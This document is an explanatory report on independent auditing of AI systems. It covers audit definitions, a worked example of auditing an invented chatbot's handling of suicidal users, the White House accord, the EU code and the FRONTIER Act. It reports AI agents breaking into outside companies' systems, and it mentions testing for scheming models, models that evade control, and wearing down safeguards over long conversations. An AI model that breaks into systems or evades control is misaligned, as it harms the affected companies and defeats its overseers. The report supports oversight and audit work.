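# Independent Audits and Intermediary Bodies for AI Systems

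## What an AI audit is and who could carry one out

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated criteria. It ends in a signed conclusion that other people can rely on. Such checks are in demand because the company knows more about its system than outsiders do. The company behind a chatbot holds the conversation logs, the complaints, its own test results and records of how its staff responded to them. Users see only their own conversations. Regulators and courts see what the company publishes and what they can legally demand, but they often demand it only after something has gone wrong.

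*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more would close only part of this gap. Some details are confidential for good reason, since a full description of a safeguard helps people who want to defeat it, and others mean little without an expert to interpret them. An independent report published by the UK government also finds that AI systems are often too complex for the people they affect to trace a decision back to its cause. People who know that a product hurt them may therefore be unable to explain how.

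Safety claims about AI still rest almost entirely on tests that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says "entirely", but some developers have voluntarily let government institutes in Britain and the United States test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found problems, which the developers then fixed.

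### Who counts as independent

The international standard for this vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), sorts reviews by the reviewer's relation to the product. In a first-party review, the company checks its own work, either directly or through a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. A second-party reviewer, such as a consumer group or a hospital trying out a chatbot before buying it, has a user's interest in the product. A third-party reviewer is not part of the company and does not use or buy its products. Government is harder to classify, because ISO/IEC counts consumer-protection regulators as second parties, while NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency, puts government in a separate category.

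AI researchers often use the same terms differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, calls a paid outside contractor a "second-party" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company. The ProPublica journalists who showed that a score for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones were third-party auditors in this sense. The hiring-software company pymetrics funded an audit of its own product, and several of its employees co-authored the paper. When the company marketed the result as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter.

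The same ambiguity applies to the newest commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Under the ISO/IEC definition, such a firm is a third party if the AI company does not control it. Under the researchers' definition, the contract alone disqualifies it. The ISO/IEC definition seems more useful because it leaves the effect of the fee open to argument.

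### Audit, evaluation, certification and rating

People use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) as if they meant the same thing. Bogen (2025) argues in *Assessing AI* that this confusion causes many misplaced expectations. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. It produces a measurement, such as how often the model gives dangerous medical advice, but somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough. An auditor sets requirements beforehand, gathers evidence, which may include evaluations, documents and interviews, and judges whether the company meets the requirements.

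Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or company meets set requirements. Accreditation is the same kind of statement about a certifier or auditor. A rating places several companies or products on a common scale so that outsiders can compare them, and a rater can often produce one from published documents without anyone's permission. Some writers define the terms differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, uses "audit" for an examination of the technology alone and "assurance" for one that also covers the company's processes. The choice of term matters little as long as auditors state what they examined.

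Few AI audits meet a strict definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of AI system integration, applied three conditions: an independent auditor, a standard that the auditor follows systematically, and an examination of the whole system for system-level risks. Most of the audits had no external auditor, their criteria varied widely, and over 66% were concepts or proposals. They looked more like evaluations than audits. Brundage and colleagues, writing about frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), held that auditing in the full sense they define did not exist at the end of 2025. But they counted the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at their least demanding level.

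### An audit from start to finish

Tarn, an invented company, has a chatbot that several million people use for conversation and advice. Tarn advertises that the chatbot handles suicidal users safely, and it agrees to an audit of that claim.

Tarn and an auditing firm begin with a contract that sets what the firm will examine, for how long, for what fee, and who may publish the result. Brundage and colleagues want the firm to disclose its financial ties and the fee to stay the same whatever the firm finds. Scope matters as much as money because Tarn may run one model in its main app, another in a voice version and a third that remembers past conversations. A clean result for the model that behaves best is no evidence about the others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating a correct finding about one part as a finding about the whole.

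The auditor next sets the criteria by turning "safely" into requirements specific enough to test. This is done before any testing so that the results don't shape the standard. The chatbot might have to recognise indirect statements of suicidal intent, withhold information about methods, point the user to a crisis line, and still do all this two hours into a conversation. Bogen warns against neglecting broader inquiry in the pursuit of precise requirements. For example, an auditor who counts crisis-line referrals could miss that the chatbot also discourages users from confiding in their families.

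Audit criteria can come from law, industry standards, clinical guidance or the company's own policies. The law covers self-harm less than it covers catastrophe. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, California's and New York's frontier AI laws omit the risk category that includes emotional dependence on chatbots and the facilitation of self-harm, and the EU's code of practice covers it only partly.

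Suppose Tarn promises in its written policy that software will flag risky conversations and a trained employee will review every flag within a day. A compliance audit checks whether Tarn does this. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the policy, if followed exactly, reduces the risk enough, given that a person in crisis may need help in less than a day. A company with a weak policy can therefore still pass a compliance audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require annual compliance audits of large frontier developers and add adequacy assessments only for the very largest, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

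The auditor then needs access. With black-box access, which only allows sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, the firm could pose as a user and see how the chatbot answers invented messages. To learn how the chatbot answered real people last month, the firm would also need logs, complaints, incident reports, the results of Tarn's internal tests, and interviews with the employees who review flags. Tarn has legitimate reasons for caution, since the logs contain some of its users' most private conversations, and the firm may have to work on Tarn's premises and computers. If Tarn withholds something without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide.

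The firm might write test conversations with the help of clinicians, some short and explicit, others long and oblique. It runs them on the version that the public uses, because a new memory feature or a looser filter can change the answers. It also repeats a sample of Tarn's own tests and traces some real flags to see what the staff did about them. Tarn must not see the test conversations beforehand or train on them afterwards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously hard to build. Rare failures are especially easy to miss. If the chatbot fails dangerously in one of every 1,000 such conversations, 200 realistic tests have about an 82% chance of finding no failure (0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times). With several million users, that failure rate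 could still affect many people, which is the main reason to want the logs.

Suppose the firm finds that the chatbot offered a crisis line in 97 of 100 short conversations and 58 of 100 long ones, and that nobody reviewed flags at weekends. It would conclude in its draft that Tarn's claim holds up reasonably well for short conversations but fails for long ones. In the report, the firm would set out its evidence, how confident it is, and what it could not examine.

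Tarn reads the draft before anyone else and can correct factual errors and dispute the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document these objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record and explain how it dealt with them, because a company could otherwise soften the conclusion without outsiders knowing.

On publication, Tarn's board and executives receive the whole report, and in some cases a regulator does too. The public gets a summary, which the auditor attests is fair. This attestation is worth insisting on because a company could otherwise misrepresent the findings. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts critics' claims that HireVue, another hiring-software company, misrepresented the results of an audit of its product and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

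A month later Tarn changes the model, and the conclusion may no longer hold. ISO/IEC calls the remedy surveillance, meaning repeated checks that keep a certificate valid. The certificate is suspended or withdrawn if the product stops meeting the requirements. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. The auditor also has to return to check whether anyone now works weekends.

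### The bodies that could do the work

A hired auditor is one of several kinds of intermediary body that could audit an AI system. An intermediary body is any organisation that obtains information from those who hold it, checks it, and passes it to the public, courts, regulators or researchers. The kinds differ mostly in what information they can obtain.

| Kind of body | What it can obtain | Whom it informs |
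|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract or a law grants: models, documents, staff interviews | The company's board, sometimes a regulator, and the public through a summary |
| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models before release, so far mostly by agreement with the developer | Its own government, the developer, and the public when it publishes |
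| Researcher-access intermediary | Company data that it can release to approved researchers under privacy rules | Researchers, and through them the public |
| Accident investigator | Logs, documents and testimony about one serious event, if the law lets it demand them | The public, regulators and the rest of the industry |
| Incident database, such as the AI Incident Database | Press reports and submissions from the public | Anyone who looks, including auditors choosing what to test |
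| Public rater | Published policies and the behaviour of products on sale | Buyers, investors and journalists |
| Overseer of auditors | Auditors' reports and working papers | Regulators and everyone who relies on audits |

Each would have seen a different part of Tarn's problem. A rater would have read the policy of reviewing flags within a day and perhaps given credit for it. An incident database might have included a news story about a death, but its operators would have had no way to check what the chatbot had written. An investigator with legal powers could have reconstructed that one case in full but learned little about how common such cases were. Only a body with access to the logs and the staff rota could have connected the deaths, the long conversations and the unstaffed weekends.

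Unlike the other bodies, the overseer examines auditors. The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board sets standards for audit firms, inspects them and disciplines them. Brundage and colleagues discuss an equivalent for AI. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators.

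### Why so much comes out in court

Lawsuits have become a main route by which product harms come to light, largely because the other routes are missing or closed. The family of someone who died after months of talking to a chatbot has no general right to see the company's tests or internal messages. An outside assessment may well not have covered the subject, since Brundage and colleagues found that most assessments concentrate on what models can do and give little attention to how companies manage risk. A lawsuit gives the family access to discovery, the stage at which each side can force the other to hand over documents and testimony. The complaint is usually public, so reporters and regulators may learn of the allegations long before any ruling. But lawsuits expose harms haphazardly, because they depend on someone suspecting the product, finding a lawyer and holding out against a settlement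 that may keep the evidence private.

### Five positions and four disputes

People who want more outside scrutiny of AI disagree about who should provide it, and their views fall into five groups.

- Companies should hire auditors voluntarily and agree on common standards, and leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.
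- Governments should license private auditors known as independent verification organizations, whose work a member of Fathom, the group behind the idea, compares to a crash test in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.
- Government inspectors should examine the companies themselves, because the state can compel access and has no client to keep happy.
- Outside researchers, incident databases and public raters should have the data and legal protection to do the work, since they do not live on the companies' fees.
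- Binding rules and lawsuits should come ahead of audits, because a badly built system of assessment could protect AI companies more than people, a danger that the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) points out.

These groups disagree about who should choose and pay the auditor, and about how much an auditor can see when a company is reluctant to share information. Some see the record of legally required audits as a start, while others see it as a warning. They also disagree about whether audits could ever uncover enough harm for people to rely less on lawsuits.

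## The case for auditors hired voluntarily by the companies

Supporters of voluntary auditing start from the premise that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model reliably, and many of their opponents agree. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) bases much of its case on this premise. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as an industry group in 2023, so the report describes outside testing as developers would like it to work.

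The Forum points out that tests of dangerous capabilities have no agreed technical standards, so different assessors' results are hard to compare. Some tests may also measure the wrong thing. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may only measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles. Outsiders who re-run a developer's tests often find problems, such as scoring errors or results that depend on small changes in wording. If a law required those tests, companies would have to keep running them even after their flaws were known. House Speaker Mike Johnson has a similar worry about legislation. He told reporters that advances in technology and the difficulty of reaching consensus had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'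 safety commitments*.

Qualified assessors are also scarce. The Forum finds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and a legal duty to hire one would increase demand long before it increased supply.

A developer's own staff know the system best, so they can help decide where auditors should look. The Forum wants developers to bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A model far below any danger threshold might need only a spot check of the developer's results, while one close to a threshold might need new tests designed by outsiders. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a similar view from a White House official, who said the companies have the most expertise.

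The last argument is that a company choosing its own assessor can refuse one whose security it doubts. An assessor may need a version of the model with weaker safeguards, or documents that explain how the safeguards work, and either would be valuable to an attacker. The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary, and only after they had shown that they could protect it.

The arguments from immature methods and scarce assessors are good, but if the tests are poor, so is much of the evidence behind the companies' own safety claims. The argument about timing is weaker. A developer that knows where a test would be most informative also knows where the results could embarrass it most, and outsiders can't tell which of these guided its choice.

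### Three jobs for an outside assessor

The Forum's report gives third-party assessment three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just short of the threshold for doing AI research on its own. The assessor could rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring to see whether the result holds. Without testing the model, the assessor could also review the design of the tests, or the developer's whole argument from test results to the decision to release. The Forum acknowledges that this last kind of review is limited, because a reviewer who only reads documents about how a safeguard should work won't see how it performs under attack.

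Robustness means testing the developer's claim with different methods that the assessor chooses. The Forum's examples include METR, which has its own tasks for measuring whether models can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming. An assessor might also attack the safeguards, for instance by wearing them down over a long conversation. This function offers the most independence, but the Forum still allows some of the work to be done in-house, provided the staff are sufficiently separate from the team that ran the original tests.

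Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help design a test because AI researchers would miss how a harmless-looking biology question could help someone make a weapon. The Forum acknowledges that the purpose is less to judge safety claims than to extend the developer's own capacity. This work is useful, but it isn't an audit and may amount to a first-party review. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had worked with outside experts even if no outsider had checked any of its claims.

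The report concentrates on extreme risks and leaves out general AI auditing and checks of legal compliance. It would not cover Tarn's chatbot and its suicidal users.

### The White House accord

Voluntary auditing became the centrepiece of US federal policy on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The administration was under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

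*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four commitments. These had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan report the deadlines.

| Commitment | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | Plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
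| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

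Supporters can fairly say that the voluntary approach is fast. Six competitors agreed to outside scrutiny while Congress was deadlocked, and if they keep to the timetable, they will have auditors about three months after signing.

But the order of the dates is odd. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must settle the standards that the auditor would presumably check, and the company writes those standards itself. Its board committee may then review compliance before the auditor has finished anything because, as Stan notes, the auditor has no deadline.

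The scope is also narrow. In the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". That is a compliance audit, and the accord doesn't require anyone to assess whether the controls are adequate. The accord gives cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into systems as examples. A company could add emotional dependence or bad medical advice to its own list, but it doesn't have to.

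The four commitments also do not provide for publishing the audit's findings. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the public may learn only that an audit took place. That would disappoint anyone who wanted audits so they could find out what the companies know.

The accord carries no penalties. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Henry Papadatos, who directs the AI safety organisation SaferAI, had objected to this kind of arrangement earlier in September, when OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents. Papadatos told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but that relying only on their goodwill was not sufficient.

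Two of the signatories, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, described the accord as a start, and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. But according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the White House adviser David Sacks treated the accord as mission accomplished.

Relying on companies' goodwill has also had mixed results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems they should not have, when a purely self-protective company might have kept quiet. But on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team and a board committee are supposed to prevent a repeat, but like an outside auditor with no right to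 publish, they will succeed only if executives listen to them.

### Who the auditors will be

Neither Reuters nor *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) names an auditor for any of the six companies in its report of the December meeting. In September, Curi described non-profit evaluators, start-ups and contractors such as Booz Allen competing for the role. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, and one former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

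METR is an obvious candidate because it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading labs. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently moved to METR. METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to judging what models can do. They are probably right, but this makes written rules on conflicts of interest more necessary, since a company won't easily find an expert with no ties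 to the labs.

The accord has no such rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap: the companies have promised independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. One company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, another could hire a rigorous firm with no ties to it, and both would have kept the promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai heads Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also by an auditor who would benefit from such rules, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless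 ones. Their commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of their proposals closely, but the accord does lack these rules.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can answer that the market is already filling the gap. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Desai mentions a new scheme from the accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. No legislature had to design it. But such a scheme binds only the companies that choose it, and a company that dislikes its requirements can look for a less strict one. Auditors who depend on these companies for income may find it hard to resist pressure to relax their requirements, and the same concern applies to licensed auditors.

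### How Europe asks for outside evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers some of what the accord omits. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models, and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect the developer's commercial secrets.

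The Code lets a developer skip the external evaluation if, for the risk in question, its model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model. The developer can also skip it if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find one. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

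Both exceptions are concessions to the developers' arguments. The first exempts models that outsiders have little reason to test, and the second allows for the shortage of evaluators. Developers could abuse either one, since they make the first judgement of how safe their model is and how hard they have searched for evaluators. But the Code weakens the claim that written standards must soon be obsolete, because it specifies who should test and what to do when nobody can, and leaves the choice of tests to people who can change it as methods improve.

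The Code calls for evaluations, which are less than a full audit of the company, and a developer can decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025.

### The objection to a patchwork of rules

In the United States, the legal alternative to voluntary audits has come from the states. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed two California bills on AI auditors that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Alliance said the bills would create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing, and could add to regulatory fragmentation. The concern is reasonable because if several states each set their own audit criteria, a company could have to pay for several audits of the same controls, and the few qualified auditors would spend their time on duplicate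 work.

One reply is that voluntary auditing is already fragmented. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that its members differ in what they want from outside assessors and how they use them, and under the accord six companies will each adopt internal standards. California's rules at least apply equally to everyone they cover, and the ban on unregistered auditors doesn't begin until 2029, which leaves time to align the rules with standards developed elsewhere.

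A single federal law would remove the fragmentation, and both Newsom and OpenAI have called for one. OpenAI supported both California bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. It signed the White House accord less than three weeks later. Fragmentation is thus a better argument for national rules than for no rules, but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

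## The case for licensed private auditors

Under a voluntary scheme, each company decides who counts as a qualified auditor. Supporters of licensing want the government to make that decision and private firms to do most of the remaining work.

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Under their proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better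 methods, and the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum rate of serious crashes and let private regulators work out which tests and driving limits would achieve it. Crashes are common enough that officials could soon tell a good regulator from a bad one. That would be harder with AI catastrophes, because a strict regulator and a lax one might both have perfect records until one of them failed.

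Fathom's independent verification organizations, or IVOs, would have less power than Clark and Hadfield's private regulators. Under the US proposals, an IVO assesses a developer and recommends changes, but only the government can impose penalties. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place" won't work. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to *What They're Saying*, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's collection of endorsements for a federal bill.

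Licensing would supply the rules on auditors that the White House accord lacks. It would also address the Frontier Model Forum's worry about writing immature tests into law, because an IVO could drop a bad test without waiting for a legislature.

### The two reviews in the FRONTIER Act

The most developed version of the idea is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

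| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside review | Compliance audit every year | The same audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |
| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | For the adequacy assessment, only a licensed IVO |

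Because a company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, a laboratory that had spent billions but had nothing to sell yet would escape both reviews, however capable its model. The bill would also let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. That looks like a mistake, because as training becomes more efficient, a model below the computing threshold could become as dangerous as one above it today.

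The compliance audit would begin a year after the bill became law. The auditor would check whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own published safety framework, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer couldn't pass by promising very little. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is inconsistent about how much of the report officials would see. One clause provides them with the redacted version, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

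In the adequacy assessment, the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and fixes achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, the level is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The government sets this outcome, which is much vaguer than a crash rate. Two IVOs could agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions because one expected the model to speed up medical research. Expertise in cybersecurity or biology doesn't settle how much a possible cure is worth, and a developer choosing between IVOs has a reason to prefer generous estimates. The bill requires minimum standards for assessments, which the Under Secretary could use to reduce disagreement, but it leaves the hardest part, how to weigh benefits against risk,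 to regulation.

The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Tarn's chatbot would fall outside the definition even if it had contributed to 60 suicides, because each death would be a separate incident.

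### From the IVO's report to publication

Suppose an IVO finishes an assessment on 1 March. It found that the developer monitors the public version of its model for attempts to plan cyberattacks, but not the version its own engineers use. The bill covers internal use, so the IVO recommends monitoring that version too.

The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, whereas Tarn, in the earlier example, saw the auditor's draft before anyone else. The bill doesn't forbid the IVO from discussing its findings with the developer before sending the final report.

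By 15 March, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or plans to do, such as monitoring half its engineers by the summer. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March, to sign an opinion on whether these steps are enough. By 31 March, the developer must file a report with the Under Secretary that includes the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment, and send the redacted copy to the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who have opted in. If an attorney general thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review them.

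The public would then know about the unmonitored engineers but perhaps not what the IVO thought of the promised fix. The bill requires the developer to publish the IVO's assessment, which the IVO wrote before the developer replied, but not the IVO's later opinion. A freedom-of-information request probably wouldn't reveal the opinion because the bill exempts this material. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to publish the opinion too.

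The bill also does not clearly require the developer to do what the IVO recommends. It penalises a developer that fails to respond or misrepresents its response, but leaves the Under Secretary to decide in later regulations when corrective action becomes mandatory.

Shorter deadlines apply when circumstances change. If the IVO learns in May that new capabilities have invalidated its March conclusions, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has another seven to judge the reply. Both documents must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the report. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, not the IVO, could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

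The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the initial decision to release a dangerous model to its developer, which has a strong incentive to go ahead. The IVO would review that decision, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a substantial change to a model. But a developer could release a new model in April and face no scheduled report on it until September, which would be too late if the first weeks after release are the most dangerous.

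### Licences and penalties

To become an IVO, a firm would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests and metrics, how it would follow up on its recommendations and keep its methods current, and who would do the work, including subcontractors. The Under Secretary could license the firm only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the firm independent of the AI industry. Independence from the industry is a stricter condition than independence from the developer under assessment, and it could exclude a firm that earned most of its income consulting for other AI companies.

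The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after a finding that the IVO had submitted a materially misleading plan, departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or broken its other duties under the bill. Revocation would also be required if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. This obsolescence rule is unusual and useful, because an auditor would otherwise have little reason to abandon a test that its clients had learned to pass.

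The remaining ground for revocation comes closest in the bill to Clark and Hadfield's accountability for results. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. It could defend itself by proving that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This defence would give an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. It might also encourage long lists of defensive recommendations, although an IVO that wrote too many could have trouble keeping clients.

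A developer that broke the rules on audits or assessments would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one. A company just above the revenue threshold for very large developers takes in about $4.6 million a day, so one continuing violation could cost it more than a fifth of its revenue each day. For a company with ten times the revenue, the maximum would be about 2%. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

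The bill bars IVOs from knowingly misleading in their reports but sets no fines for them. The main penalty they would face is losing their licence, since the bill also makes them largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes.

### The bill's progress and its supporters

The bill is still far from becoming law. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the July provisions may change. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will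 have to introduce it again.

Much of the bill's support comes from organisations that work on AI safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but said it still had flaws and looked hard to pass. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called it the strongest federal proposal so far and asked for clearer auditing provisions. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likes it for the opposite reason to most safety advocates, because it limits oversight to a handful of companies.

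OpenAI has endorsed parts of this approach, the first time it has supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a June 2026 essay, proposing that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold and that unsafe models be blocked from release or withdrawn. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, contrasts this with Anthropic's position in 2024, when the company wanted to try out a testing regime before anyone decided what the law should require.

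The FRONTIER Act's supporters disagree most about what would happen to state laws. The bill would stop states from requiring developers to have catastrophic risks audited. States could still protect minors from harmful chatbots and regulate businesses that use AI. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the single national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. An earlier draft would have restricted the states for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version covers fewer state laws but has no expiry date, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises.

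AVERI reasonably wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. If Congress had passed the bill in January 2027, federal compliance audits would have had to begin by January 2028, about when Illinois's audits are due to start, so little would have been lost. If Congress passes it a year later, developers in Illinois could lose their state audit requirement and have no federal one for up to a year.

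### What the states have enacted

| Law | What it creates | Must a company hire an auditor? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audits for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A system for designating IVOs | No | Agency must set the rules by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A public registry of AI auditors | No | Ban on unregistered auditors begins in 2029 |
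| Virginia HB 797 | A study | No | No date for audits |

Illinois has made audits compulsory without first building a licensing system for auditors. Auditors there will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the state's frontier AI law and assess its internal controls. The developer will publish a summary of the findings, and the state's attorney general and emergency management agency can see the reports. The federal bill lists nearly the same contents for its compliance audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, according to the California committee's analysis. But auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and few yet exist for frontier AI, so in the first years a developer and its auditor may have to decide between themselves what a proper audit involves.

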